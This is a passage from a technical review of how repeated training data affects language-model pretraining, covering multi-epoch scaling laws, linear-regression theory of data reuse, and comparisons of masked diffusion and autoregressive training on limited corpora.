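Qin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the budget. In their experiments, the value of a repeated token at a fixed number of epochs falls as tokens per parameter increase. They count only unique tokens in that ratio, while Chai and Xiong also count repeats. The two ratios are proportional when the number of epochs is fixed, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain the conflict.

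The two groups measured η differently. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a one-pass law fitted to all their model sizes. Chai and Xiong trained extra one-epoch models at each size and read the equivalent number of fresh tokens off those measured losses. They object that solving a fitted law magnifies its errors. If the law is wrong by a small amount δL, the inferred number of effective tokens is wrong by roughly

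δL × D^(1+β) / (β × B),

with B and β from the one-pass law, so the error grows faster than the dataset itself. When they applied this method to their own grid, the upward trend in η disappeared and no consistent trend replaced it.

The objection has some merit, because Qin and colleagues' one-pass law has a typical error of about 4% of the loss. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion fresh tokens, that is about 0.12 natural-logarithm units, while doubling the fresh text would lower the loss by only about 0.18. Qin's group acknowledges that η absorbs any misfit in the one-pass law and sometimes comes out above 1. Estimates of η from measured curves are also sensitive to small errors. Chai and Xiong's model of about 59 million parameters, trained twice on 25 billion tokens, gave η = 0.85, but a shift of up to 0.002 bits per byte in its loss could put η anywhere from 0.63 to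 1.12.

Magnified errors are probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because they are largest when text is plentiful and the loss curve is flat, while the two groups disagree most when text is scarce. The table compares the value of a repeated token after eight epochs in Chai and Xiong's runs with the value from Qin and colleagues' fitted law for a 100-million-parameter model.

| Total tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter | Chai and Xiong, measured | Qin and colleagues, fitted law |
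|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | zero or below | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2.5 | below 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 37.5 | about 0.65 | 0.61 |

The results of Qin and colleagues and those of Chai and Xiong nearly agree at 300 total tokens per parameter. At 5, repeated tokens are almost as good as fresh text in Qin and colleagues' results but worthless in Chai and Xiong's. A likely reason is weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned, up to a value of 1.6, and Chai and Xiong left out. If weight decay keeps a model with so little text per parameter from memorizing it, the model still has a lot to learn from each extra pass. Repeats are then worth most at the low ratios where they would do the most harm without weight decay.

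On this reading, each group's results hold for its own training recipe. The dispute was still open in October 2026. A direct test would repeat Chai and Xiong's grid with weight decay tuned for each run and read the values off measured one-epoch losses.

### A small part of the corpus, repeated many times

All of these grids repeat every document in the corpus equally often. In real corpora, a few documents appear many times because filters miss some duplicates, and developers deliberately repeat sources they consider valuable, such as encyclopedias.

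Hernandez and colleagues ran the first controlled study of uneven repetition in 2022, training every model on 100 billion tokens. When 10% of those tokens came from a repeated subset, the damage was small for a few repeats, large for an intermediate number and small again for very many. The most harmful number of repeats depended on model size. With about 1,200 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 55% of their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 80% of its size. With about 120 repeats, models below 100 million parameters were almost unharmed, and the damage was greatest at around 1 billion parameters.

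The damage peaked where the model's training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, which means the model had only just memorized the subset. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing a subset of intermediate size takes up much of the model's capacity. A tiny subset needs little capacity, and the model cannot memorize a large one in the repeats available.

They also found that repeated data hurt general skills more than the average loss suggests. They tested how well models could continue a paragraph that the input had already repeated several times, which requires copying rather than knowledge. When 3% of training tokens were repeated at the most damaging frequency, models did no better on this test than models a third of their size, although their average loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller. The repeated data also damaged induction heads, the parts of the network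 that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

Because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, an 800-million-parameter model got about 125 tokens per parameter, while a 1.5-million-parameter model got about 67,000. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. As before, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool, and they varied the pool's size, so the same number of repeated tokens could come from a large pool repeated a few times or a tiny one repeated thousands of times.

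Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, at 1.0 to 4.2% above a run without repetition. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of some 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to the parameter count N, as N^−0.96, and hardly depended on the length of training. At 800 million parameters, this trend gives about 65 repeats, not far from the roughly 100 in the 2022 study.

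Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a loss increase of a few percent can be equivalent to wasting a lot of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against compute for runs without repetition, then used it to estimate how much compute would have reached the same loss as the runs with repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst repetition wasted 19% of the compute for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. The curve has three constants and is based on six runs, so these percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak.

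In Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, the size of the most damaging pool of repeated data grows slightly slower than compute, with an exponent of 0.93, although they write that it grows faster. It grows faster than the training set: for a model with N parameters, the pool grows roughly as N^1.84 and the training set as N. If the trend continued, the most harmful number of repeats would fall to two at about 30 billion parameters, and ordinary leftover duplicates would then do the most damage. But that is about 90 times larger than any model they trained, and the peaks in damage are broad, so the extrapolation is more a reason to test larger models than a forecast.

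They also showed that a similar peak can appear without a neural network. In their example, a simple linear model predicts an outcome from some of its causes and has no access to the others. These hidden causes vary across fresh examples, so their effects tend to cancel, but copies of one example all share the same hidden causes, so their errors add up. A few copies carry too little weight to matter, and when there are very many, the model already fits them exactly and further copies barely change it. The harm is greatest in between. In simulations, the pool size that did the most harm grew with the number of causes available to the model, much as it grows with parameter count in language models.

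Chai and Xiong's experiments with partly repeated data lie on the rising side of this peak. They trained 45-million-parameter models with up to 32 repeats of a subset, far below the roughly 1,000 repeats at which the trend above places the peak for that size. All nine mixtures did worse than fresh data on web pages, code and books. But the damage was only about a quarter of what their whole-corpus formula implies, even after scaling the formula's estimate down to the repeated share of the tokens. Doubling that share with the subset's z unchanged roughly tripled the damage.

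### A limited pool of documents

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), models of 34 to 344 million parameters trained entirely on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Smaller pools therefore meant more exact repeats. The training stream grew in proportion to model size. The small models scaled normally even with small pools, but small pools hurt the larger models more and more as size increased. A developer who tests a small pool only on small models would therefore underestimate how much it would hurt the full-size model.

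The design makes this outcome very likely. When the pool of unique data is fixed and each model trains on about 20 total tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger makes ten times as many passes over the data and has a tenth as many unique tokens per parameter. Together, these changes make z roughly a hundred times larger.

Kazdan and colleagues give a different reason, which is that larger models also treat documents with the same meaning as duplicates. They found that a document and its translation would cause more similar weight adjustments in more capable models. They also found that close matches in meaning within a large web corpus multiplied faster than expected once the corpus passed about 10 million documents. So a corpus without exact copies could still be repetitive for a strong model.

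Their training runs don't test this, because every duplicate was an exact copy, which their theory counts as a full duplicate for a model of any size. The runs do provide evidence on whether size matters beyond unique tokens per parameter. A law based only on the ratio of model size to pool size predicted too little damage for the smallest pool, and the fit improved when damage could also grow with compute. This agrees with Lovelace and colleagues' finding that larger models are hurt more even when their text grows in proportion to their size.

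### Choosing a repeat count from smaller models

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied the common practical case of mixing a scarce specialist corpus with plentiful web text. The specialist corpus had 100 million tokens and always supplied 80% of the training tokens, so each extra pass over it also added fresh web text and lengthened the run. They measured held-out loss on the specialist text, in natural-logarithm units per token.

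The best number of passes generally fell as model size increased. On Wikipedia text, it was 48 for a 35-million-parameter model, 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million. On a corpus of formal mathematics, it was 16 at 50 million parameters and 8 at both 80 million and 520 million. For the largest model, training for 8 passes instead of 16 lowered the loss by 0.52 and halved the compute, and a second experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement. Four passes were worse than eight.

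A small model's best setting can thus work very badly for a larger model. Copying the 80-million-parameter model's best repeat count to the 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text. Wang and Kanamori instead trained 35-, 50- and 80-million-parameter models at seven repeat counts. For each count, they fitted a straight line to excess loss against the logarithm of model size and extended the line to the larger model. They planned to train the large model only at the three most promising counts. To check the method, they trained at all seven, and the shortlist contained the best count for both corpora at 200 million and 520 million parameters. Training only the shortlist would have saved about two-thirds of the compute.

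Predicting the exact best number of passes over the data worked less well. The formula fitted for this has one term that falls with more passes and another that rises in proportion to model size times passes. The best number of passes is where the two slopes cancel, which makes it proportional to N^(−2/3), where N is model size. At 200 million parameters, the formula predicted 9.7 passes for medical text and 11.4 for legal text, close to the measured 11 and 12. For the 520-million-parameter model on mathematics, it predicted 4 passes, but 8 worked better.

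The trend can reverse when total tokens per parameter stay fixed. Under this condition, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), cited by Wang and Kanamori, found that the preferred number of repeats rose slightly with model size.

### Same counts, different order

Runs with the same N, U and R can end with different losses if the data comes in a different order. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on the same 1 billion tokens in three orders. In the first, the model went through the whole corpus before starting again. In the second, they also shuffled the shards (the blocks of text that make up the corpus) in each epoch, which changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. In the third, the model processed each shard repeatedly before moving on to the next. That raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, several times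 the 0.09 that the 1-billion-parameter model in the earlier table gained from three extra epochs.

How the repeats are spread over documents has a smaller effect. One experiment compared two training setups with the same number of total tokens, unique tokens and extra repeats. In the first, half of the training tokens came from text processed twice. In the second, a third came from text processed four times. The second, more concentrated setup was worse by 0.004 bits per byte on average, and worse in all 18 paired comparisons across three sources and six sets of random seeds.

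The back-to-back runs also show that a common test for overfitting, the gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on training text, can be misleading. For the 511-million-parameter model at eight epochs, replaying shards back to back cut this gap from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte while raising the loss on new text. The model probably memorized each shard during its replays and forgot most of it while training on later ones, so by the end its old training text was almost as hard to predict as new text.

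## A proof that larger datasets can be repeated more

The experiments and most of the fitted laws suggest that repetition does less harm when a model trains on more unique text, but they do not show why. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Tingkai Yan, Haodong Wen and colleagues derived the effect of dataset size mathematically for linear regression, a simple model, and then tested the result on a small language model.

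### Linear regression and the effective reuse rate

Linear regression predicts a number from d features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, so the model has d parameters. In the theory, each outcome is the prediction from one true set of weights plus random noise with variance σ².

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic form of the method that trains language models. It starts with all weights at zero, takes one sample at a time, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that sample. The learning rate, γ, scales these moves. In each new epoch, the program shuffles the samples and goes through them again. Excess risk is the model's average error on new samples, minus the part caused by noise, which no model could predict.

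In these theorems N is the number of samples, not the number of parameters. It corresponds to the unique tokens U of the scaling laws, and K is the number of epochs. The effective reuse rate is

E(K, N) = N′/N,

where N′ is the smallest number of fresh samples with which a single pass does at least as well as K epochs over N samples. Each run uses the best learning rate for its length. If four epochs over 1 million samples match one pass over 3 million, then E is 3. When E equals K, repeated samples are as good as fresh ones. The value of a repeated token that Chai and Xiong measured is (E − 1)/(K − 1).

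### A ceiling that comes from noise

The main theorem assumes strong convexity, which means that every feature varies by at least some fixed amount across samples, so the data carry information about every weight. It also assumes that the learning rate stays constant during a run and that K grows no faster than N^0.1. Under these conditions,

- E ≈ K when K is much smaller than log N;
- E ≈ (v_mean / 4v_min) × log N when K is much larger than log N.

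Here v_mean is the average variance of the features, v_min is the smallest, and log is the natural logarithm. If all features have the same variance, the ceiling is (log N)/4, or about 3.5 for a million samples and 5.2 for a billion. In that case, training on a million samples for any length of time gives a result no better than one pass over roughly 3.5 million distinct samples.

The proof splits the excess risk into bias, the error left over from the starting weights, and variance, the error that noise introduces. For a run of many epochs, the sum is approximately

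c × e^(−2 v_min γKN) + γ d v_mean σ²/4 + σ²d/(2N),

where c depends on the true weights. The exponential is the bias. It shrinks with training, and the feature with the smallest variance is the slowest to learn. The middle term is jitter: each step also fits the noise in its sample, which knocks the weights about in proportion to the learning rate. The last term is the error of the best possible fit to these particular N samples, whose noise is the same in every epoch.

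The best learning rate is about log(KN)/(2 v_min KN), just high enough to remove nearly all the bias. With this rate, the jitter after one pass is proportional to (log N)/N, which is larger than the last term, σ²d/(2N), by a factor proportional to log N. Training for K epochs allows a lower learning rate, which reduces the jitter almost K-fold, as K times as much fresh data would. Once K reaches the order of log N, the jitter falls below σ²d/(2N), and further epochs reduce the error very little. A larger dataset can be repeated more because the ratio of the one-pass jitter to σ²d/(2N) grows with N.

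The last term is negligible when K is small, because the learning rate is then high enough that the weights mostly lose the effect of a sample's noise before the sample is repeated. The model therefore processes the repeated sample almost as if it were new.

The ratio d/N in the last term is the number of parameters per unique sample. The overfitting penalty in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* also depends on this ratio, but that penalty, which was fitted to language models, keeps growing with extra epochs, while the d/N term does not. Since each run in the theorem uses the best learning rate for its length, the theorem, like the effective-data laws, does not cover cases where repeating data makes the model worse.

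The theorem holds in the limit of very large datasets. N^0.1 exceeds log N only above about 10¹⁵ samples, so for any realistic dataset K cannot be both below N^0.1 and well above log N. Yan and colleagues chose the exponent 0.1 to simplify the calculation and note that it may be stricter than necessary. Their simulations are therefore important evidence. With 100 features of equal variance and between 3 and 20 epochs, E rose roughly in line with log N and then leveled off near K, as the theorem predicts.

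### A ceiling that comes from rare features

In natural language a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A second set of theorems models this with noise-free data in which each sample contains a single feature. Feature number i appears with probability proportional to i^−(a−b), where a − b > 1, and its squared size is i^−b. Rare features are therefore also small, which makes them slow to learn.

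In this setting, E ≈ K as long as K is much smaller than N^(b/(a−b)). For larger K, E levels off at a value proportional to N^(b/(a−b)).

The exponent comes from counting features. A dataset of N samples contains roughly the N^(1/(a−b)) most common features. After K epochs, the model has learned only about the first (KN)^(1/a) of them, because the weights of small features change slowly. Each extra epoch adds to the learned features until K reaches about N^(b/(a−b)). By then the model has learned every feature in the dataset, and more repetition can't teach it features that never appear there. A larger dataset contains more of the rare, small features that need many epochs to learn, so it can be repeated more times before repetition stops helping.

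Yan and colleagues simulated this case with a = 4.5, b = 1 and 100,000 features. The ceiling grew as N^0.279, close to the predicted exponent of 2/7, or 0.286. At that rate, ten times as much data nearly doubles the ceiling, whereas under the logarithmic law it rises by only a sixth between 1 million and 10 million samples.

The ceiling depends on how quickly feature sizes shrink with rarity, as well as on dataset size. In a variant where each feature has the same overall variance as before but sizes shrink much more slowly with rarity, the ceiling grows only as a power of log N.

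### The language-model check

Yan and colleagues trained a next-token model with 331 million parameters, 117 million of them outside the embeddings, on subsets of the web corpus DCLM. They used subsets of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2 billion tokens and trained for 100 epochs on each. A control run made one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens, as many as the longest repeated run processed.

The group kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, as in the theory, which also makes checkpoints from the middle of a run comparable. For each checkpoint trained on repeated data, they found the point on the one-pass curve with the same held-out loss, which gives E. They defined the saturation point as the number of epochs at which E first falls below 0.75K.

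They then repeated the test with a decaying learning rate, which is closer to ordinary practice. Starting from checkpoints after 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, they trained for one more epoch while lowering the rate a hundredfold.

| Unique tokens | Unique tokens per non-embedding parameter | Saturation point, constant rate (measured) | Saturation point, decaying rate (fitted line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4.3 | 4.8 epochs | 3.6 epochs |
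| 1 billion | 8.5 | 5.2 epochs | 5.3 epochs |
| 2 billion | 17 | 5.8 epochs | 6.9 epochs |

Larger datasets could be repeated more under both learning rate schedules. The fitted lines are 0.80 × log N + 5.21 for the constant rate and 2.35 × log N + 5.25 for the decaying rate, with N in billions of tokens. Doubling the data therefore adds about half an epoch with the constant rate and 1.6 epochs with the decaying rate.

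The data can't confirm the logarithmic form, because a small power of N would fit about as well over a tenfold range of dataset sizes. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the logarithm holds for language models in general. The decaying-rate line is also less direct evidence, because they estimated each saturation point from a three-constant curve fitted to only four losses. All the constant-rate runs used a learning rate of 0.001, whereas the theorem compares runs each at its best rate, which falls as K increases. Tuning the rate for each run might have made long repetition look better.

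Learning-rate decay is a problem for the theory too. The factor log N arises because a constant rate must be high enough to remove the bias and low enough to limit the jitter. A rate that starts high and then falls can do both in one pass. For such schedules, Yan and colleagues found that the ceiling under strong convexity is proportional to the condition number (the ratio of the largest feature variance to the smallest) and stops growing with N for large datasets. So their main theorem does not imply that larger datasets can be repeated more under the schedules developers normally use, although their decaying-rate experiment showed the stronger effect of dataset size. This objection applies less to the result for rare features, because that result involves no noise and therefore no jitter.

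A simpler explanation for the result is that the model stayed the same size, so ten times as many unique tokens also meant ten times as many per parameter. For this model, Chai and Xiong's critical epoch count, where a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, is about 6, 7 and 9 for the three datasets in the table. These counts are higher partly because the threshold is looser, since E = 0.75K at five epochs means that a repeated token is still worth 69% of a fresh one. They also rise with dataset size, but in Chai and Xiong's account the benefit disappears if the model grows along with the dataset. The experiment used only one model size, and testing whether dataset size matters in its own right would require several.

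### Comparison with the 2023 constant

E also levels off in the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, but the constant R\* ≈ 15.4 sets its ceiling at 16.4 for datasets of every size.

Under the 2023 law, E falls below 0.75K at about 11.4 epochs for every dataset. In the DCLM experiment with a constant learning rate, this happened at 4.8 to 5.8 epochs, about half as many. On the fitted lines, the threshold reaches 11.4 epochs at a dataset size of 14 billion tokens with the decaying rate and 2.4 trillion with the constant rate. Both figures are extrapolations for a single small model, and they differ so much that we can conclude little from the experiment about corpora of the size that developers use.

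How serious an error it is to use a fixed R\* depends on which theorem better describes real text. Between 10 billion and 100 billion samples, the logarithmic ceiling rises by only 10%, so a constant would be a good approximation. The ceiling for rare features, with the exponent from the simulation, would nearly double over the same range.

### Model size, memorization and rising loss

Under strong convexity, the number of features d stays fixed while N grows, so there are always many samples for each weight and the model has too few weights to memorize them. The T5 experiments were at the opposite extreme, with as few as 0.05 unique tokens per parameter, and the theorem does not apply there. Surprisingly, the theorem's formula implies that enlarging the model with features of the same variance as the others leaves the ceiling unchanged, and adding weaker features raises it, because v_min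 falls.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, made model size a separate variable. Their linear model has M parameters and works with random combinations of a much longer list of features. Feature i has variance i^−a and contributes i^−b to the outcome; these exponents differ from the ones in the Zipf model. After L steps, counting repeats, the excess error is roughly

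M^(1−b) + L^((1−b)/a) + min(M, L^(1/a))/N.

The first term is error from the model's limited size, which training does not reduce. The second falls as training continues, whether the samples are new or repeated. The third is variance, which grows with training until it reaches M/N. A large model that trains for too long therefore ends up with more error from noise than a small one, as in the language-model experiments.

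When a is greater than b, repeated samples are about as useful as fresh ones for up to N^(a/b−1) epochs. Lin and colleagues simulated a = 2 and b = 1.5, which gives N^(1/3) epochs, or on the order of 10 for 1,000 samples and 100 for a million. When b is greater than a, the outcome depends mostly on the strongest features, and repetition does not improve the rate at which error falls.

In this theory, the best number of steps is about N^(a/b) for every model large enough to use the data. It doesn't fall as the model grows, but in Chai and Xiong's runs on a fixed corpus it did. The linear theory therefore correctly predicts the direction in which the harm from overtraining changes with model size, but not when that harm begins.

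A linear model's loss can also turn upward without any noise in the data. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, studied models with as many parameters as training samples. Late in training, part of the test loss grows as the square root of training time. With P samples, this growth starts after a time proportional to P^b, where b > 1 measures how quickly the feature variances fall. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, that is about P^(b−1) epochs, so a larger model with a proportionally larger dataset could train for more epochs before its loss rose. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports the opposite trend for language models, with a penalty for repetition that grows when model and dataset size both double.

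Yang and colleagues also trained language models on 10 to 100 million tokens of FineWeb. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs across these corpus sizes, and the best number of epochs varied more with model size than with corpus size.

All of these theories take the features as given, but a neural network learns its features during training. Repeated text may affect that learning differently from how it affects the fitting of weights. In slides on the paper, Wen lists feature learning and the effect of model size on the reuse rate among the questions the analysis leaves open.

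## Comparing training objectives on the same limited data

The T5 experiments did not settle whether next-token prediction itself makes a model quick to overfit. In 2025 several groups tested this by training autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it, alongside masked diffusion models, which restore tokens hidden at random. On small corpora the diffusion models kept improving for hundreds of epochs, long after the autoregressive models had begun to overfit. The groups disagree about how much of this advantage comes from the diffusion objective and how much from random noise in the input, which developers can also add to an autoregressive model.

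### The two losses

For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the autoregressive loss is

L_AR = −Σ log p(x_j | x₁, …, x_{j−1}), summed over positions j = 2 to T.

A six-token sentence therefore gives the model five prediction tasks: predicting the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. These tasks are the same in every epoch.

In masked diffusion, the training program first draws a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability r. The model predicts the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, including those that come later in the text. The loss is

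L_diff = −average over r and over masks of (1/r) × Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions i.

The factor 1/r compensates for the number of hidden tokens. Without it, a text with 10% of its tokens hidden would count about a ninth as much as one with 90% hidden.

There are 63 ways to hide at least one token of the six-token sentence "The cat sat on the mat". The program might hide "cat" and "mat" in one epoch and "sat on the" in the next. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the length most of these studies used, there are about 2²⁰⁴⁸ ways. The model can still memorize the text, but to benefit from that it has to rebuild the text from any fragment.

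This variety makes learning slower. On average the program hides half the tokens, so each pass gives about half as many predictions as autoregressive training. The model also has to learn to predict tokens in any order, not only left to right. Because r is uniform, the diffusion loss equals the average loss over every order in which the tokens could be revealed one at a time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimated that a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model makes the best use of compute with about 94 billion fresh tokens, compared with 20 billion for an autoregressive model of that size.

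### 100 million tokens, repeated up to 500 times

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of C4. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs. Both kinds had the same architecture and training settings, except that the diffusion models could use tokens on both sides of a gap. The table shows the best model of each kind on 100 million tokens, with parameter counts calculated from the reported compute.

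| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Epochs | 50 | 500 |
| Parameters | about 144 million | about 417 million |
| Compute | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |

The diffusion model's loss was 0.16 lower, but it used 29 times as much compute. With the small compute budget that is best for a single epoch, the autoregressive model did better, at 7.07 compared with 10.65 for diffusion. Random guessing over this vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing at that budget.

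The group also fitted the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues to both kinds of model. The constant R\* was about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models, so 100 epochs are equivalent to about 31 epochs of fresh text for an autoregressive model and 91 for a diffusion model. The law fits diffusion models much better, explaining 98% of the variation against 76% for autoregressive models, probably because it cannot represent the rising loss of autoregressive models that overfit.

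The compute at which diffusion catches up grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens, so doubling the corpus multiplies that compute about 4.5-fold. The fitted formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 100 million tokens and about 2 × 10²⁸ for a trillion, which is more than the Chinchilla rule prescribes for a model with 10 trillion parameters. The trillion-token figure is an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, but it suggests that diffusion's advantage matters mainly for small corpora, such as those for rare languages or specialist fields.

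The best diffusion model scored higher than the autoregressive model on eight of nine language benchmarks. The largest gain was on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the diffusion model scored 68.7% and the autoregressive model 58.1%. Other gains were two or three points on tests where both models scored close to chance. With 500 million unique tokens, a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model trained for 130 epochs beat the best autoregressive model on seven of the nine benchmarks. The group stopped training it only because they ran out of compute.

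### The crossover at a billion parameters

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, ran a similar comparison on more text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, repeating web text that contained between 0.5 billion and 96 billion unique tokens. With about 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, or 192 to 64 epochs, diffusion overtook the autoregressive model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With more unique text, the autoregressive model still led at the end of training. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion, so the group claims that diffusion gets three times as much out of the same data.

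The crossover came earlier with larger models, as expected from the earlier sections. On 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters made the autoregressive models worse and the diffusion models better. Even the smallest diffusion model beat the autoregressive models of every size. The worst autoregressive model was a mixture of experts with 8 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, which did worse than dense models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. This conflicts with the T5 result that dense models and mixtures of similar total size overfit alike.

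Diffusion models outperformed autoregressive models in two longer runs. In the first, a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, against 41% and 29% for the autoregressive model. The second compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. Diffusion took the lead early on the MBPP coding tests, but only near the end of training on the HumanEval coding tests. The two sets of tests differ in whether the model gets worked examples first, so when diffusion overtakes depends partly on how the models are tested.

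### Diffusion models overfit too

The data-constrained law in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* describes when a diffusion model's loss turns upward. It keeps the one-pass formula but replaces D with an effective amount of data that can shrink:

D′ = U × R^1.49 × exp(−[(R − 1)/R_p]^0.40), where R_p = 254 × U^0.39 / N^0.55.

The power of R represents learning from extra epochs, and the exponential represents overfitting. For 1 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, R_p is about 9. The effective data is about 11 times U after 10 epochs and 72 times U after 100, and peaks at about 89 times U after about 260 epochs. Chai and Xiong found that next-token training did best at about 4 epochs for a model and corpus of that size.

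The fit used about 23,000 runs, and its exponents have the same signs as those for autoregressive models, so harm from repetition begins later with more unique tokens and earlier with more parameters. If the model and its corpus both grow tenfold, harm begins after about 30% fewer epochs. Changing the objective therefore moves the point at which harm begins, but dataset size and parameter count still affect it.

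The predicted epoch counts are rough. Ni and colleagues report that their fit tends to overestimate the best number of epochs and underestimate the best model size. They also removed the second descent from runs with double descent. For 400 million parameters and 100 million tokens, their law predicts an upturn in loss at 175 epochs. But Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a model of about that size for 500 epochs on 100 million tokens of the same corpus and saw no overfitting.

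### What the losses and the benchmarks measure

Diffusion and autoregressive losses measure slightly different quantities. An autoregressive loss is the exact negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. A diffusion model can produce the same text in many orders, so its probability for the text is an average over orders. The diffusion loss averages the logarithms instead, which gives an upper bound on the true value. In a one-pass fit, the loss that remains even for a perfect diffusion model was 2.41, compared with 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the corrected one. Differences in text and tokenizer could account for some of that gap.

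This bias works against diffusion. If a diffusion model's measured loss is 3.55, its true loss is 3.55 or lower, so its lead over an autoregressive model at 3.71 is at least 0.16. The training settings are a more serious problem for the comparison. Both head-to-head studies took their settings from autoregressive practice and describe this as a handicap for diffusion. But developers chose those settings for training with little repetition, and an autoregressive model needs much stronger protection against overfitting when it makes 50 or 100 passes over the data.

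Benchmark scores can keep improving after the held-out loss has started to rise. Ni and colleagues examined this in a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks the answer with the lowest loss, so only the differences between answers matter. Suppose the loss on the right answer rises from 3.0 to 3.5 while the loss on the wrong answers rises from 3.4 to 4.2. The model has become worse at predicting text, but the gap in favor of the right answer has grown from 0.4 to 0.7. Ni and colleagues found that both losses rose and the gap widened throughout training. They suggest that a model trained on the same text many times becomes overconfident, which sharply raises its loss wherever it is wrong.

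The fitted laws therefore describe damage that appears before multiple-choice scores fall. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter autoregressive model's held-out loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, while its benchmark scores began to fall after about 84.

### Random masking without diffusion

Gao and colleagues offer a rival explanation for diffusion's advantage. Masked diffusion differs from next-token training in two ways. It hides part of the input, and it changes what the model predicts and from which side. To separate the two, they trained a third kind of model that predicts the next token at every position, as usual, but with a random share of the input tokens hidden. They drew a new share between 0 and 100% for each passage and called the method token dropout. For the passage "A B C D",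 the model might get "A, mask, C" and still have to predict "B C D".

All the models had 0.6 billion parameters and trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens of mixed web text, code and mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on six language benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8% |
| Next-token prediction with token dropout | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
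| Next-token prediction, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Token dropout alone gave almost the same accuracy as full diffusion, and the two models' loss curves were nearly identical. This suggests that diffusion resists harm from repeated data because it hides some of the input, rather than because it changes the prediction task. Diffusion also makes half as many predictions per pass, but that can't be the only reason for its resistance, since token dropout leaves the number of predictions unchanged.

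Masking a fixed 10% of the input did not stop the autoregressive model from overfitting, but masking 30% or 50% did. When the masked share was chosen at random, the loss was higher early in training but improved faster later.

The regularized models in the last two rows of the table weaken the case for diffusion more, because they outperform it with ordinary inputs and next-token prediction. Nearly half of dropout's lead over plain next-token training comes from LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, but the regularized models also beat diffusion on each of the other five benchmarks.

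The two earlier groups had tried similar remedies. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid input tokens or dropped 25 to 75% of attention weights (which set how much the model uses each earlier token), but neither method lowered the held-out loss of a 140-million-parameter autoregressive model. Ni and colleagues tried masking and dropout at rates from 10 to 90%. Both helped, but the best autoregressive model still performed well below diffusion and had stopped improving by the end of training.

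Several differences could explain the conflict:

- Gao and colleagues had five unique tokens per parameter, compared with one for Ni and about 0.7 for Prabhudesai. Regularization may be enough at five and not at one.
- The type of dropout differs. Gao and colleagues also found that dropout on attention weights stops the loss from rising but hardly improves benchmark scores. Prabhudesai's group did not test dropout in the feed-forward layers, where it worked best.
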